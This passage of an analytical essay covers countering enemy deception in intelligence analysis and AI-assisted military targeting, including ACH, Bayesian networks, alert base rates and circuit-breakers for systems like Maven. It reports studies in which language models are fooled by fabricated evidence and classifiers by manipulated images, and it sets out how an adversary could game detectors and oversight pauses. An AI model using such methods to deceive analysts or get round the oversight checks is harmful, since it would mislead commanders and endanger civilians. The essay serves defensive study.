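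It is debatable how much of this is ACH's fault. In *Formal Methods of Countering Deception and Misperception in Intelligence Analysis*, Pope, Jøsang and McAnally agree with the criticism but note that analysts can reasonably read Heuer's directions as instructions to estimate P(E|H). They expect the most trouble when evidence looks like a cause of the hypothesis, because people then tend to reason from cause to effect. An analyst who compares each item across a complete set of hypotheses, including an innocent explanation and a bluff, already does much of what Stech and Elsässer want. The mistake is easiest to make when the matrix omits the bluff.

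### From possible plans to a list of things to look for

Stech and Elsässer call their modified method ACH-CD, for "counter-deception". Analysts must include deceptive courses of action among the hypotheses. For each hypothesis, they must estimate how probable each item of evidence would be if the hypothesis were true and if it were false.

They built two programs that partly automate this. For tactical problems, the user states what the enemy might want to achieve, and the software generates plans that would achieve it. It then converts the plans into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows link each plan to the events it would cause and each event to the reports it would produce. Each link carries probabilities, so a new report changes the computed probability of every plan. The software also ranks the possible observations by their likelihood ratios. For strategic questions, such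 as whether a country has a weapons programme, analysts supply the hypotheses themselves, and the software adds one called "Other". Estimating the probabilities takes the most time. With three hypotheses and 18 items of evidence, analysts must make 108 estimates.

Analysts can use the ranking to decide where to send their sensors. Observations with a ratio near 1 are not worth collecting, and knowing which ones these are helps analysts avoid treating everything as support for what they already believe. The ranking also covers cases where analysts look for something and don't find it, which people find hard to reason about. In the first krypton case, a reliable search that found no krypton would cut the probability of a programme from 10 percent to about 1 percent.

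Pope and colleagues warn against discarding weak evidence, which Heuer's method allows analysts to do. Suppose one impressive sign has a likelihood ratio of 16 in favour of an attack in the north, and four minor signs each have a ratio of one half. If the signs are independent, the ratios multiply, and the four minor signs exactly cancel the impressive one. An analyst who discards them is left with only the sign that a deceiver had most reason to stage. Pope and colleagues also doubt that the hypothesis with the least evidence against it is usually right, because some of that evidence may come from untrustworthy sources.

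*Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (Kott and Ownby, 2015) treats discovering deception as one of three main tasks for software that reasons about an opponent. Work on such software includes the US military's RAID system, which has a deception module. But such software can help either side. Stech and Elsässer point out that a deception planner could use their ranking to decide what to hide and what to fake. *Analytic Abduction* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes how an adversary might exploit the analyst's method. The adversary can imitate a different actor, or keep the evidence so ambiguous that the analyst never commits to an answer. Most dangerously, the adversary can find a wrong explanation that the analyst is already inclined to accept and supply evidence for it. The analyst then becomes confident enough to act, so a rule that requires high confidence before acting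 offers no protection.

### One bad source or a coordinated plan

Stech and Elsässer use "local deception" for a problem with a single source, such as a broken sensor or a dishonest agent, and "global deception" for an adversary's coordinated effort across many sources. An agent who invents a story for money may send the same report as a double agent who invents it for the enemy, and fog may spoil a photograph in the same way as a deliberate smokescreen.

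The difference between local problems and an enemy's plan appears only across many reports. Local problems should be scattered, while a plan should affect different sensors consistently over time. Suppose each of three sensors has a 10 percent chance of missing a convoy for ordinary reasons, and an enemy hiding the convoy would defeat all three. If the prior probability of such a plan is 1 percent, one missed sighting raises it to 9 percent, two to 50 percent and three to 91 percent.

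This calculation assumes that ordinary failures are independent, but fog over the whole valley could blind several cameras at once and look like a plan. Honest reports of a real event also agree with each other. Consistency is therefore most useful as evidence of a plan when the reports agree on something that would be odd without one, such as three sensors failing in the one place where the enemy would want them to fail. Analysts using the software must judge how likely each observation is with and without a coordinated deception, so the result still depends on their experience.

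### Midway, with hindsight

Stech and Elsässer illustrate their method with the Japanese plan to invade Midway in June 1942. Japan expected to surprise the US Pacific Fleet and draw its remaining carriers into battle after the invasion. But American codebreakers had reconstructed about 90 percent of the plan. The US Navy used false radio traffic to suggest that its carriers were still in the south-west Pacific, then ambushed the Japanese force and sank four of its carriers.

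Stech and Elsässer considered what Japanese analysts could have concluded from their own intelligence. The analysts had noticed, for example, that none of their long-range reconnaissance flights to Midway had returned. They heard American carriers on the radio in the South Pacific but had not seen them since mid-May. Stech and Elsässer gave the hypotheses prior probabilities that reflected Japanese expectations, then entered the evidence into a Bayesian network.

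| Hypothesis | Prior | April 1942 | May 1942 | 3 June 1942 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US surprised, responds as Japan expects | 70% | 69% | 29% | Under 2% |
| US surprised, does not respond | 20% | 20% | 1% | Under 1% |
| US carriers waiting near Midway | 9% | 10% | 70% | 98% |
| Other | 1% | 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

These figures imply that the evidence favoured an ambush over the expected response by a factor of at least 380. Simple counts of the evidence were much less decisive. In the ordinary ACH matrix, ten items favoured the ambush and seven opposed it. In the ACH-CD matrix, nine favoured it and seven opposed it. The near-certainty came from the network's probabilities, which Stech and Elsässer chose 62 years after the battle.

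They also knew which reports would turn out to matter. Their matrices include a naval staff warning that never reached the Japanese carriers, and a Japanese scout's sighting of the American carriers on the morning of the battle, about two hours before US dive bombers struck. Because the paper examines a single real deception, it gives no false-alarm rate. The same method might have predicted an ambush before many operations where no ambush was waiting. A fairer test would give disguised cases, some deceptive and some honest, to analysts who did not know the outcomes.

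Participants in Japanese war games in May raised the possibility of American carriers appearing on the flank, but the umpire's decisions prevented any serious planning for it. The Japanese navy considered the hypotheses one at a time and never compared all the evidence with all of them. A matrix could have revealed this gap, though a confident command might still have ignored it.

### Trials with analysts

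Intelligence agencies have taught ACH for decades, but researchers have tested it only a few times, with discouraging results. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just learned ACH with colleagues who had not. The ACH group was better at judging which information was useful, but its probability estimates were slightly less accurate. By contrast, statistically adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then combining the estimates of several analysts, reduced the average error by 61 percent.

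Analysts may also fail to use the method as its designer intended. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019, *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*) randomly assigned 50 analysts to use ACH or not. Those using it did not follow all the steps. The evidence that ACH reduced bias was mixed, and it may have increased inconsistency and error. Karvetski and Mandel (2020, *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*) gave 227 people evidence from sources of varying reliability, which is closer to real intelligence work. ACH did not make their probability judgements more coherent.

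None of these experiments tested ACH-CD or included an opponent planting evidence, so they do not show that the counter-deception version fails. But analysts who skip steps in the simple method are unlikely to make 108 careful estimates under time pressure.

### Language models as deception analysts

*Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence* (Sarkadi, 2024) describes this work as tedious and mentally demanding, and software could take over much of it. *GroundWork* (2026) presents a tool that uses a language model to find evidence and fill in a matrix much like Heuer's. In one demonstration, an analyst entered two opposing five-year forecasts about dependence on China for magnets. Much of the evidence described conditions that both forecasts shared, so it did not help to choose between them. An analyst who had looked for support for only one forecast would have found plenty. The demonstration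 did not measure the tool's accuracy, but it shows the kind of help that a deception filter needs.

Giving a model a structured technique does not reliably improve its reasoning. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to propose explanations for 988 cases, including accidents and computer failures, from evidence with the conclusions removed. They then let the models choose from 12 analytic techniques, including ACH, and a judging model compared the answers. With the techniques, Kimi K2.5 gained 88 rating points, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost nearly 60. These changes are substantial, since about 360 points separated the best and worst models without the techniques. In some cases the techniques led models to narrow their list of explanations too far. That would be a serious fault in a deception filter, because deception often seems the least likely explanation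 at first.

A model that reads the evidence can also be fooled by it. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models fabricate evidence for false claims and revise it until it seemed credible. On average, the evidence raised the tested models' belief in the claims by 93 percent. For the subtlest claims, GPT-5's average belief rose from 1.9 to 3.9 on a five-point scale. They then had an "analyst" model infer the intent behind the evidence and add a warning before it. With warnings from GPT-4.1, GPT-5's belief fell to 2.8.

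This is close to a deception alert, but it has two weaknesses. First, GPT-4.1 also wrote the fabricated evidence, which may have helped it recognise the tricks. Warnings from a different model, Qwen2.5-72B, reduced belief by only 11 percent on average, compared with 32 percent for GPT-4.1. Second, the reported results cover only false claims. To show that intent was recognisable, Wan and colleagues had GPT-5 judge whether each item supported its claim, which it did about 99 percent of the time, but honest evidence supports its claim too. A model that warned about every persuasive document would score well on this test, even though its warnings would be useless to a commander.

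Two studies of games come closer to reasoning about an enemy's plan. In Diplomacy, a board game, players negotiate in private before moving their armies, and they often lie. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, used Cicero, an AI that plays at a human level, to estimate how good each position was for each player. When one player proposed a deal, their detector calculated three numbers:

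- The "bait" is how much better off the recipient would be by accepting, if the proposer kept his promise.
- The "switch" is how much the recipient would lose if he accepted and the proposer broke his promise.
- The "edge" is how much the proposer would gain if the recipient did as he asked.

Suppose a position is worth 10 points to the recipient if he refuses the deal, 14 if both sides honour it and 4 if the proposer betrays him. The bait is the 4 points he gains over refusing if the deal is honoured, and the switch is the 10 points he loses if it is betrayed instead. If the proposer also stands to gain from the recipient's move, the offer looks too good to be true. A classifier combined the bait, the switch and the proposer's gain with the text of the message.

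The researchers tested the plan-based detector on 1,000 messages, 80 of them lies. It caught 19 lies and wrongly flagged one honest message. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 455 messages, 412 of them wrongly. About 9 percent of its flags were correct, hardly better than the 8 percent expected from random flagging. A larger model might do better. On a second set of games, 73 percent of the plan-based detector's flags were correct.

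However, the detector missed three quarters of the lies. Two thirds of the missed lies contained no specific proposal about moves, so it had no plan to evaluate. Its low false-alarm rate would suit a warning system that interrupts people only when the evidence of deception is strong, but the absence of an alert would be little evidence that a message was honest.

In the game Avalon, two secret saboteurs try to ruin their team's missions. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five players. A mission by Alice and Bob fails, then one by Carol and Dave fails. Each pair must include a saboteur, so Eve must be innocent, but some smaller reasoning models failed to work this out. The researchers therefore used a network similar to the Midway one to calculate how likely each player was to be a saboteur. They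 used a language model only to judge from the conversation whether suspicion of each player should rise, fall or stay the same.

Teams with three of these agents and one human won 10 of 15 games against human saboteurs. Teams with agents based on a reasoning model, OpenAI's o4-mini, won 4 of 15. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). Even with the smallest language model, the network won 75 percent of its games against other AI players without using the conversation.

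Both systems had advantages that an intelligence officer lacks. Cicero could put a value on every position because Diplomacy has fixed rules and a clear way to win. The Avalon network was trained on more than 100,000 earlier games, and the exact number of saboteurs was known. But it used only first-order reasoning, inferring who the saboteurs were but not what they thought it had inferred. A saboteur who understood the network could choose moves to keep its estimates pointing to another player.

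## How often an alert is right and when it should stop a decision

Whether a filter checks the data or analyzes the enemy's plan, an officer who receives its alert must decide whether to stop what the software has recommended. The right choice depends on how likely the alert is to be right and on what would be gained or lost by pausing.

### The chance that an alert is right

Call the base rate of deception b, the filter's hit rate h and its false-alarm rate f. A share b of all inputs is deceptive and the filter flags a share h of these, so correct alerts make up h·b of all inputs. The remaining 1−b are honest and the filter flags a share f of them, so false alerts make up f·(1−b). Dividing the correct alerts by all the alerts gives the probability that an alert is right:

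P = h·b / [h·b + f·(1−b)]

This is Bayes' rule again, as in the krypton example.

Suppose a system produces 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, one of which rests on a deception, and the filter has a hit rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The deception, hit and false-alarm rates are illustrative, not measurements of Maven. On average, the filter will raise 0.9 correct alerts and 9.99 false ones (1 percent of 999) an hour, so about 8 percent of its roughly 11 hourly alerts will be right.

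The figure of 1,000 decisions an hour began as a goal. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reported that army leaders hoped units would make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, counting targets dismissed as well as targets chosen. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, the satellite-intelligence chief, still called it a "new vision" in May 2025, according to MeriTalk's *NGA expands Maven AI system in year of AI, Whitworth says* (2025). He later gave the figure as Maven's capacity. The 8 percent would be the same at 100 decisions an hour, because it depends only on the rates.

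The table gives the chance that an alert is right under other assumptions, with the hit rate still at 90 percent.

| Deceptive recommendations per 1,000 | False-alarm rate 5% | False-alarm rate 1% | False-alarm rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 8% | 47% |
| 10 | 15% | 48% | 90% |
| 100 | 67% | 91% | 99% |

When deception is rare, the share of alerts that are right depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the hit rate. A filter that caught every deception would raise that share only from 8 percent to 9, while one with a tenth of the false alarms would raise it to 47. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, found the same for software that detects computer intruders. Axelsson assumed a small network that logs a million records a day, about 20 of them left by intruders. Even if a detector missed nothing, only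 two thirds of its alarms would be right at a rate of one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records. At one per 1,000, about 2 percent would be right, and Axelsson expected that people would stop caring about the alarms.

On the day of a major deception, the same filter could move from the top row of the table to the bottom row, where most alerts are right. Officers who had learned over quiet months that alerts are nearly always wrong would then ignore these alerts too.

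The calculation is easier to extend using odds. In the example, the filter is 90 times as likely to flag a deceptive recommendation as an honest one, so an alert has a likelihood ratio of 90. The odds of deception start at 1 to 999, and an alert raises them to about 1 to 11. But 90 is an average over all alerts. An anomaly score barely over the limit might have a ratio of 10, which would put the chance of deception at 1 percent, while an extreme score might have a ratio of 1,000, which would put it at 50 percent. Commanders can't tell these alerts apart if the filter shows them only a red light.

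### When a pause is worth its cost

Even if most alerts are wrong, it can make sense to pause for all of them. Let L be the loss that a pause avoids if the recommendation is deceptive, and D the cost of delaying a sound one. A pause saves L with probability P and costs D with probability 1−P, so on average it is worthwhile when

P·L > (1−P)·D, which is the same as P > D/(D+L)

In the example, (1−P)/P is 9.99/0.9, so L must exceed about 11 times D.

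Other fields use the same rule. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the medical version, in which a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1+B/H). B, the net benefit of treating a sick patient, corresponds to L, and H, the net harm of treating a healthy one, corresponds to D. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies the rule to cybersecurity alerts. It assumes that missing an attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 1/11, or 9.1 percent. The 8 percent alert would fall just short. Both uses require probabilities that match real frequencies, and there will rarely be enough confirmed deceptions to check this for a deception filter.

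The threshold has to vary with the decision because L and D do. The point values in the table are invented. Striking a decoy loses 100 points through wasted munitions, revealed positions and perhaps civilian deaths. The check exposes nine decoys in ten, so pausing a strike on a decoy avoids a loss of 90 points on average.

| Decision | L | D | Pause if the chance of deception exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
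| Send a drone for a closer look | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Strike a bunker | 90 | 2 | 2% |
| Strike a launcher that may soon leave | 90 | 20 | 18% |
| Fire at an incoming missile | 1 | 100 | 99% |

An alert with an 8 percent chance of being right should stop only the strike on the bunker. The commander can recall the drone if it finds nothing, so a mistaken order does little harm. The strike on the bunker can't be undone, but it can wait because the bunker will still be there in an hour. If families live beside the launcher, L might rise to 450, and the threshold for that strike would fall from 18 to 4 percent. The formula can't determine how many points those families are worth, so someone has to decide. It also doesn't replace the legal duty to take feasible steps to verify a target.

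A poor check also weakens the case for pausing. If it exposed only half of all decoys, the threshold for the bunker would rise from 2 to 4 percent, because the commander would often wait and then hit the decoy anyway.

Checking is also no longer the best response once deception is likely enough. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. Doctors should withhold treatment below the lower one, test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one. For the bunker, suppose that abandoning a sound strike loses 20 points and the other figures are unchanged. The commander should then strike if the chance of deception is under 2 percent and check if it is between 2 and 64 percent. Above 64 percent, the commander should abandon the strike without checking, because the check misses one decoy in ten.

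A second filter with the same error rates can help the commander decide whether to strike, if its errors are independent of the first filter's. If the second filter also flags the bunker, the chance of deception rises from 8 to 89 percent, and the commander should drop the target. If it does not, the chance falls to 0.9 percent, and the strike can go ahead.

Reversible orders can still lead to disaster. In 1944 the Germans could have moved their divisions away from Calais on any day, but the deception persuaded them to leave the divisions there. A circuit-breaker that only paused new orders would never have triggered. An alert about a whole assessment should therefore also force a review of the standing decisions based on it.

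### Three reports or one

All these calculations go wrong if the software counts the same evidence more than once. Suppose analysts think there is a 10 percent chance that a launcher is hidden on a farm. Three reports then arrive, each four times as likely to appear if the launcher is there than if it isn't. If the reports are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to 64, and the chance rises to 88 percent. If two are copies of the third, the combined ratio is only 4, and the chance is 31 percent. If the software counts the copies as independent, an enemy who planted the original report can raise its estimate to 88 percent by fooling only one source.

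Double-counting can also produce false alerts. If three filters read one corrupted image and all object to it, that is a single objection.

Software often passes on finished probabilities, which are harder to combine than likelihood ratios. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that multiplying the odds is correct only if the sources started from the same prior and saw independent evidence, and the software then removes the extra copy of the prior. Suppose two analysts each start at 10 percent, read one report and arrive at 30 percent. If they read different, independent reports, the combined chance is 62 percent. If they read the same report, it is still 30 percent. Simply multiplying their odds would give 16 percent, because it would count the 10 percent prior twice.

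Lines of reasoning also commonly overlap in part. Suppose two of them depend on the same intercepted call, which has a 50 percent chance of being genuine. Each also depends on a separate photograph, which an analyst has an 80 percent chance of reading correctly. Each line then has a 40 percent chance of holding up. If they were independent, the chance that at least one held up would be 64 percent. The true figure is 48 percent, because both fail if the call was staged. Tammet and colleagues show that with three or more lines of reasoning, knowing how much each pair overlaps isn't enough. The system has to keep a list of what each line relies on, which is another use for the custody record.

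A list of documents will not reveal every shared origin. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) warns of "algorithmic monoculture", in which people who rely on shared models lose the variety of thinking that would let someone notice what the models miss. When the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* in 2026, Maven's language-model features had run only on Anthropic's models. A Pentagon official quoted there called the department "single-threaded on one vendor" and promised that this would not happen again. Two headquarters that asked Maven's assistants about the same evidence would have been consulting the same model, so their agreement would have been weaker evidence than agreement between two independent analysts.

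### Limits set before the battle

Officers under fire are poorly placed to estimate L and D. In *Untying the OODA Loop*, White (2026), a deputy director at the US Army War College, argues that commanders should set the limits before fighting starts. White discusses "predict-act" systems, in which software forecasts an event and responds automatically once its confidence passes a preset level. Air defences such as Phalanx and Iron Dome already work this way because people react too slowly to stop a missile. An enemy could feed such systems false signals to provoke a predictable response. In the worst case, the automated systems of two nuclear powers might set each other off, much as trading algorithms did in the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, which erased about a trillion dollars of market value in minutes.

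White wants circuit-breakers and anomaly filters that alert commanders to strategic deception. The system would automatically respond to uncertainty with restraint, perhaps by taking up a defensive posture or going into "silent standby". Commanders would require near-certainty before automated action in an ambiguous crisis but accept less certainty in fast defensive fighting. They would also order random audits in which staff manually reconstruct the reasoning behind a machine's plan.

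The pause rule supports these settings. L is enormous in a crisis because an automated mistake could start a war, and D is enormous in missile defence. But White's article is a proposal without a detailed design or trial, and it relies on confidence levels. Requiring more confidence will screen out blurred images but not good decoys, so commanders need a separate limit on the probability of deception.

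Restraint is also the wrong default when the enemy wants inaction, as the Allies did at Calais.

### What the circuit-breaker does

A circuit-breaker that can only stop everything or nothing will either halt too many decisions or go unused. The table sets out a graded design.

| Response | When it applies | What stops | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | The chance of deception is below the threshold for this decision | Nothing | The officer notes it and carries on |
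| Demand a second source | The chance is above the threshold and a check is possible in time | The final order | A report from an independent source |
| Hold | The check points to deception, or many alerts trace back to one source | Every order that relies on the suspect source | A named officer clears the source or discards it |
| Return to manual procedure | The software or its main data may be corrupt | All use of its recommendations | Technical staff test the system on trusted data |

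How much delay a pause causes depends on where it falls in the process. CSIS says a Maven user can select a target, compare the available weapons and order the strike on one screen. The circuit-breaker could lock only the last step. If an aircraft needs 25 minutes to reach the target and the check takes 20, the check can finish during the flight without delaying the strike. The warning also has to travel with the data, because a lock on one headquarters' screen would not protect another headquarters that received the same intelligence without the warning. Tom's Hardware reports that Whitworth expected Maven to begin sending commands "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June 2026, with no human handling it on the way.

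A check that delays a decision should be able to change it. One reader who replied to White's article wanted pauses "calibrated by echelon and consequence", and suggested that staff ask which single indicator would most alter their assessment. For a suspected decoy launcher, that indicator might be engine heat, while a second look at the same photograph would seldom be worth waiting for.

Someone must be able to override a hold, because some alerts will be wrong when a delay does serious harm. For defensive fire, the officer on the spot should be able to do this immediately. For a planned strike, it should be someone who has the authority to approve the strike and did not nominate the target. Whoever overrides a hold should have to record a reason. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, goes further and would make human verification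 mandatory for lethal action, especially where civilians are likely to die, and have independent boards investigate every AI failure. These boards should review targets lost during holds as well as bad strikes, because officers held accountable for only one of these errors will learn to make the other.

A hold should expire when no check under way could still change the decision. Whether the order then goes through or lapses should be decided in advance. If it goes through, an enemy only has to keep the deception from being confirmed before the hold expires. If it lapses, an enemy can cancel a strike by prompting an alert. For a strike on a fixed target, lapsing is usually better, because the staff can nominate the target again with fresh data. Defensive fire should go through. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for a similar dilemma in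 computer security, where acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless.

Staffing also limits how many alerts can be checked. If each check takes an analyst half an hour, 11 alerts an hour will keep five or six analysts constantly busy. A false-alarm rate of 5 percent would produce about 51 alerts an hour and require 25 analysts, more than the entire 20-person targeting cell described earlier.

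Under attack, alerts may arrive much faster than this because the enemy is using more deception or provoking alarms. Staff should then first handle the cases where a pause has the largest expected benefit, P·L − (1−P)·D, rather than the oldest cases. They should also group alerts by origin. If 60 alerts trace back to one radar, an officer can set that radar aside and rerun the recommendations without it, which replaces 60 checks with one decision. Commanders can prepare a few groups of settings in advance, such as for a crisis or missile defence, and name the officer who may switch between them. Because an enemy might fake an attack to get the looser settings, that officer should have evidence from outside the software before switching.

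Returning to manual procedure is a last resort. If 20 people with Maven match the output of 2,000 without it, the same 20 working by hand might manage about a hundredth of their usual pace. They would have to limit themselves to a few vital targets. They would also need practice, which is a good reason for White's audits.

### Delay as the enemy's aim

The strongest practical objection to circuit-breakers is that they slow down the side that has them. A stock exchange can halt trading for everyone, but a commander can pause only his own forces. *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that human review can be both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage when the enemy lets its machines act alone. It starts with cyber defence, citing an industry tracker in which the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first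 known attack using it fell below a year around 2021 and below a day in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 takes a similar view of speed in general, holding that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI.

These are claims that D in the pause rule is large. D is plainly large for missile defence and some cyber attacks, but the claim is a poor argument for hurrying a strike on a bunker. In the example, a circuit-breaker would also delay at most 11 recommendations in 1,000.

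That average is less reassuring if the enemy can influence which 11 cases it covers. A commander may estimate D from ordinary delays, most of which do little harm. But an enemy who wants time to move a launcher will try to trigger an alert about it just before it leaves.

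## What theory says about an adversary who knows the filter

An enemy who triggers an alert just before a launcher leaves is an informed adversary, one who knows that the filter exists and adapts to it. Nobody can list everything such an enemy might try, but mathematicians can sometimes prove, under certain assumptions, what no filter can do, whatever the enemy tries.

### Outvoting false sensors

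Suppose five sensors measure how far a vehicle has travelled along a road, and ignore measurement error for now. Three sensors report 5 kilometres and two report 3. If the enemy controls at most two sensors, the vehicle must be at 5 kilometres. If the enemy might control three, the vehicle could be at either place, and no calculation can determine which.

*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) proves a general version of this for systems that change over time and sensors that measure different things. A defender can be sure of recovering the true state only if the enemy controls fewer than half of the sensors. Collecting readings for longer does not raise this limit. Two different states can both explain the same readings if neither requires more false sensors than the enemy might control. Correcting for q false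 sensors therefore requires any two possible states to produce different readings on more than 2q sensors. Five sensors are enough to correct for two false ones, but not three.

The proof lets false sensors report any value, which favours the enemy. It also assumes that the defender knows exactly how the system moves, that the rules of motion are linear, that honest sensors make no errors and that the enemy controls the same sensors throughout. These further assumptions mostly favour the defender, so a real system may fail when fewer than half of its sensors are false. A sensor counts as false when its readings are false, whether or not the enemy has broken into it, so five cameras that photograph the same inflatable launcher count as five false sensors.

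Raising an alert is easier than correcting the error. If four of the five sensors falsely report 3 kilometres and the honest one reports 5, the defender can tell from the disagreement that something is wrong. *On Redundant Observability* (Lee, Shim and Eun, 2018) gives the exact conditions. To detect q false sensors, the defender must be able to work out the state from the sensors that remain after removing any q of them, and to correct the error, from those that remain after removing any 2q. With five sensors that measure the same thing, the defender can therefore detect up to four false ones but correct for only two.

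A system can raise an alert once it establishes that the readings cannot all be true, but to find the truth it must also know which ones to discard. This is a good argument for using a circuit-breaker instead of software that corrects its own inputs without alerting anyone. If four of five sensors gave the same false reading, a program that discarded the outlier would remove the only true reading and then report perfect agreement.

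The result also holds when sensors have measurement error. Suppose an honest sensor is never off by more than 10 metres. The rule in *On Redundant Observability* would then raise an alert if any reading differed from the average of the five by more than 10 × √5, or about 22 metres. Honest errors alone cannot cause a difference that large. If there is no alert and at least one sensor is honest, the average is within about 22 metres of that sensor's reading, which is within 10 metres of the truth. The enemy can therefore shift the average without causing an alert, but the average stays within about 32 metres of the truth. This limit does not hold if all five sensors are false.

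### Manipulated images

An enemy can sometimes alter an image so slightly that people notice nothing but a classifier mistakes a launcher for a truck. A robust classifier gives the right label despite any alteration up to a certain size. A robust detector may reject an altered image instead of labelling it. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that this option does not make the task much easier, contrary to what many researchers had expected. Anyone with a detector that withstands alterations of a given size can use it to build a classifier that withstands alterations half as large.

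Suppose the detector withstands alterations of up to 8 units, and the enemy alters a picture of a launcher by 4. If the detector accepts the altered picture, the detector's label is correct. If it rejects the picture, a program searches every picture within 4 units of the altered one until it finds one that the detector accepts. The search must succeed, because the original picture is within that range. The picture it finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 units from the original, so the detector must label it correctly, as a launcher.

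This search would take far too long to be practical. But it needs no extra training data, and there is evidence that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. Anyone who claims impressive detection is therefore also claiming a breakthrough in classification. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the results reported for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any then known. For one of the 12, the distance score of Lee, Lee and colleagues described earlier, the results implied a classifier that was right on at least 81 percent of altered images, when the best real one at the time was right on 59 percent. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks, not against attackers who adapted to the detector.

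The sensor bound and Tramèr's result have the same source in coding theory, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. How much this factor of two helps a defender depends on what the defender could already withstand. Detecting four false sensors instead of correcting two is a large gain. But if the best classifiers withstand only tiny alterations, a detector that withstands alterations twice as large is still weak.

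A military buyer can use the result to check a supplier's claims by asking whether anyone can correctly classify images with alterations half as large as those the supplier claims to detect. The result applies only to small changes to a genuine input, measured by a proper mathematical distance, so it doesn't cover an inflatable launcher or a forged document. Tramèr could not extend it to conspicuous patches stuck onto an object.

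### Unfamiliar inputs

Anomaly scores are meant to catch inputs unlike anything in the training data, including new decoys. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked when a program that has seen only normal data can learn to do this. They counted it as having learned only if its performance approached the best possible as it received more data, whatever the share of abnormal inputs.

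There is a proof that a filter trained only on normal inputs cannot, in general, learn to detect abnormal ones if the two can look the same. Suppose half of all real launchers and half of all decoys look warm to an infrared camera, and the remaining decoys look cold. If 10 of 100 objects are decoys, the filter makes fewer mistakes by passing warm objects, which misses 5 decoys, than by flagging them, which wrongly flags 45 launchers. If 90 of the 100 are decoys, it should flag warm objects. The filter cannot learn which rule is better from training data that contain only launchers, and the enemy decides how many decoys there are.

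Learning can fail even if normal and abnormal inputs never look the same. With infinitely many possible inputs, any set of examples leaves gaps, and a new input in a gap might be an unusual launcher or a new decoy. Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which learning is possible, such as when abnormal images differ clearly from normal ones in both subject and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

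Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider these results too pessimistic, since such detectors work reasonably well in practice. They use a weaker standard, in which the amount of data needed can vary between situations, and show that several of the impossible cases then become possible. This is less reassuring for an armed force, which might know that enough data would solve its problem without knowing how much is enough. An informed adversary also has good reason to avoid the favourable cases, since a decoy that differs from a real launcher in both subject and style would be unconvincing.

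### How often to check

These proofs concern what a filter can detect, but the adversary also chooses how often to deceive, and the defender how often to check. Game theorists study such choices with inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources tries to catch someone who gains from breaking a rule. They have applied these games to arms control, tax audits and fare evasion.

Suppose the commander loses 100 points by acting on a deception and 5 points for each check. The enemy gains 100 if the commander acts on a deception without checking and loses 25 if a check exposes it. Suppose also, for now, that a check always exposes a deception.

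| | Enemy is honest | Enemy deceives |
|---|---|---|
| Commander checks | Commander −5, enemy 0 | Commander −5, enemy −25 |
| Commander does not check | Commander 0, enemy 0 | Commander −100, enemy +100 |

No fixed strategy is stable for either side. If the commander always checked, the enemy would stop deceiving. The commander would then stop checking, and the enemy would start deceiving again. In equilibrium, both sides choose at random, at rates where neither can gain by changing.

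Let q be the share of occasions on which the enemy deceives. The commander loses 5 every time they check, and 100q on average when they don't. These losses are equal when q is 5 percent. The commander would always check if the enemy deceived more often than that, and would never check if the enemy deceived less often.

Let p be the share of occasions on which the commander checks. The enemy gains an average of 100(1−p) − 25p, or 100 − 125p, by deceiving and nothing by being honest. These are equal when p is 100/125, or 80 percent.

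Each side's rate therefore depends on the other side's payoffs. If the commander loses 1 point per check instead of 5, deception falls to 1 percent but the checking rate stays at 80 percent. Raising the enemy's loss when caught from 25 points to 100 leaves deception at 5 percent but lets the commander check only half the time.

In this equilibrium the commander loses 5 points per decision on average, the same as when checking everything. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) discusses how an inspector can do better by announcing a strategy and committing to it. If the enemy believes the commander will check slightly more than 80 percent of the time, the enemy expects to lose points on average by deceiving. The enemy therefore stops, and the commander's average loss falls to about 4 points.

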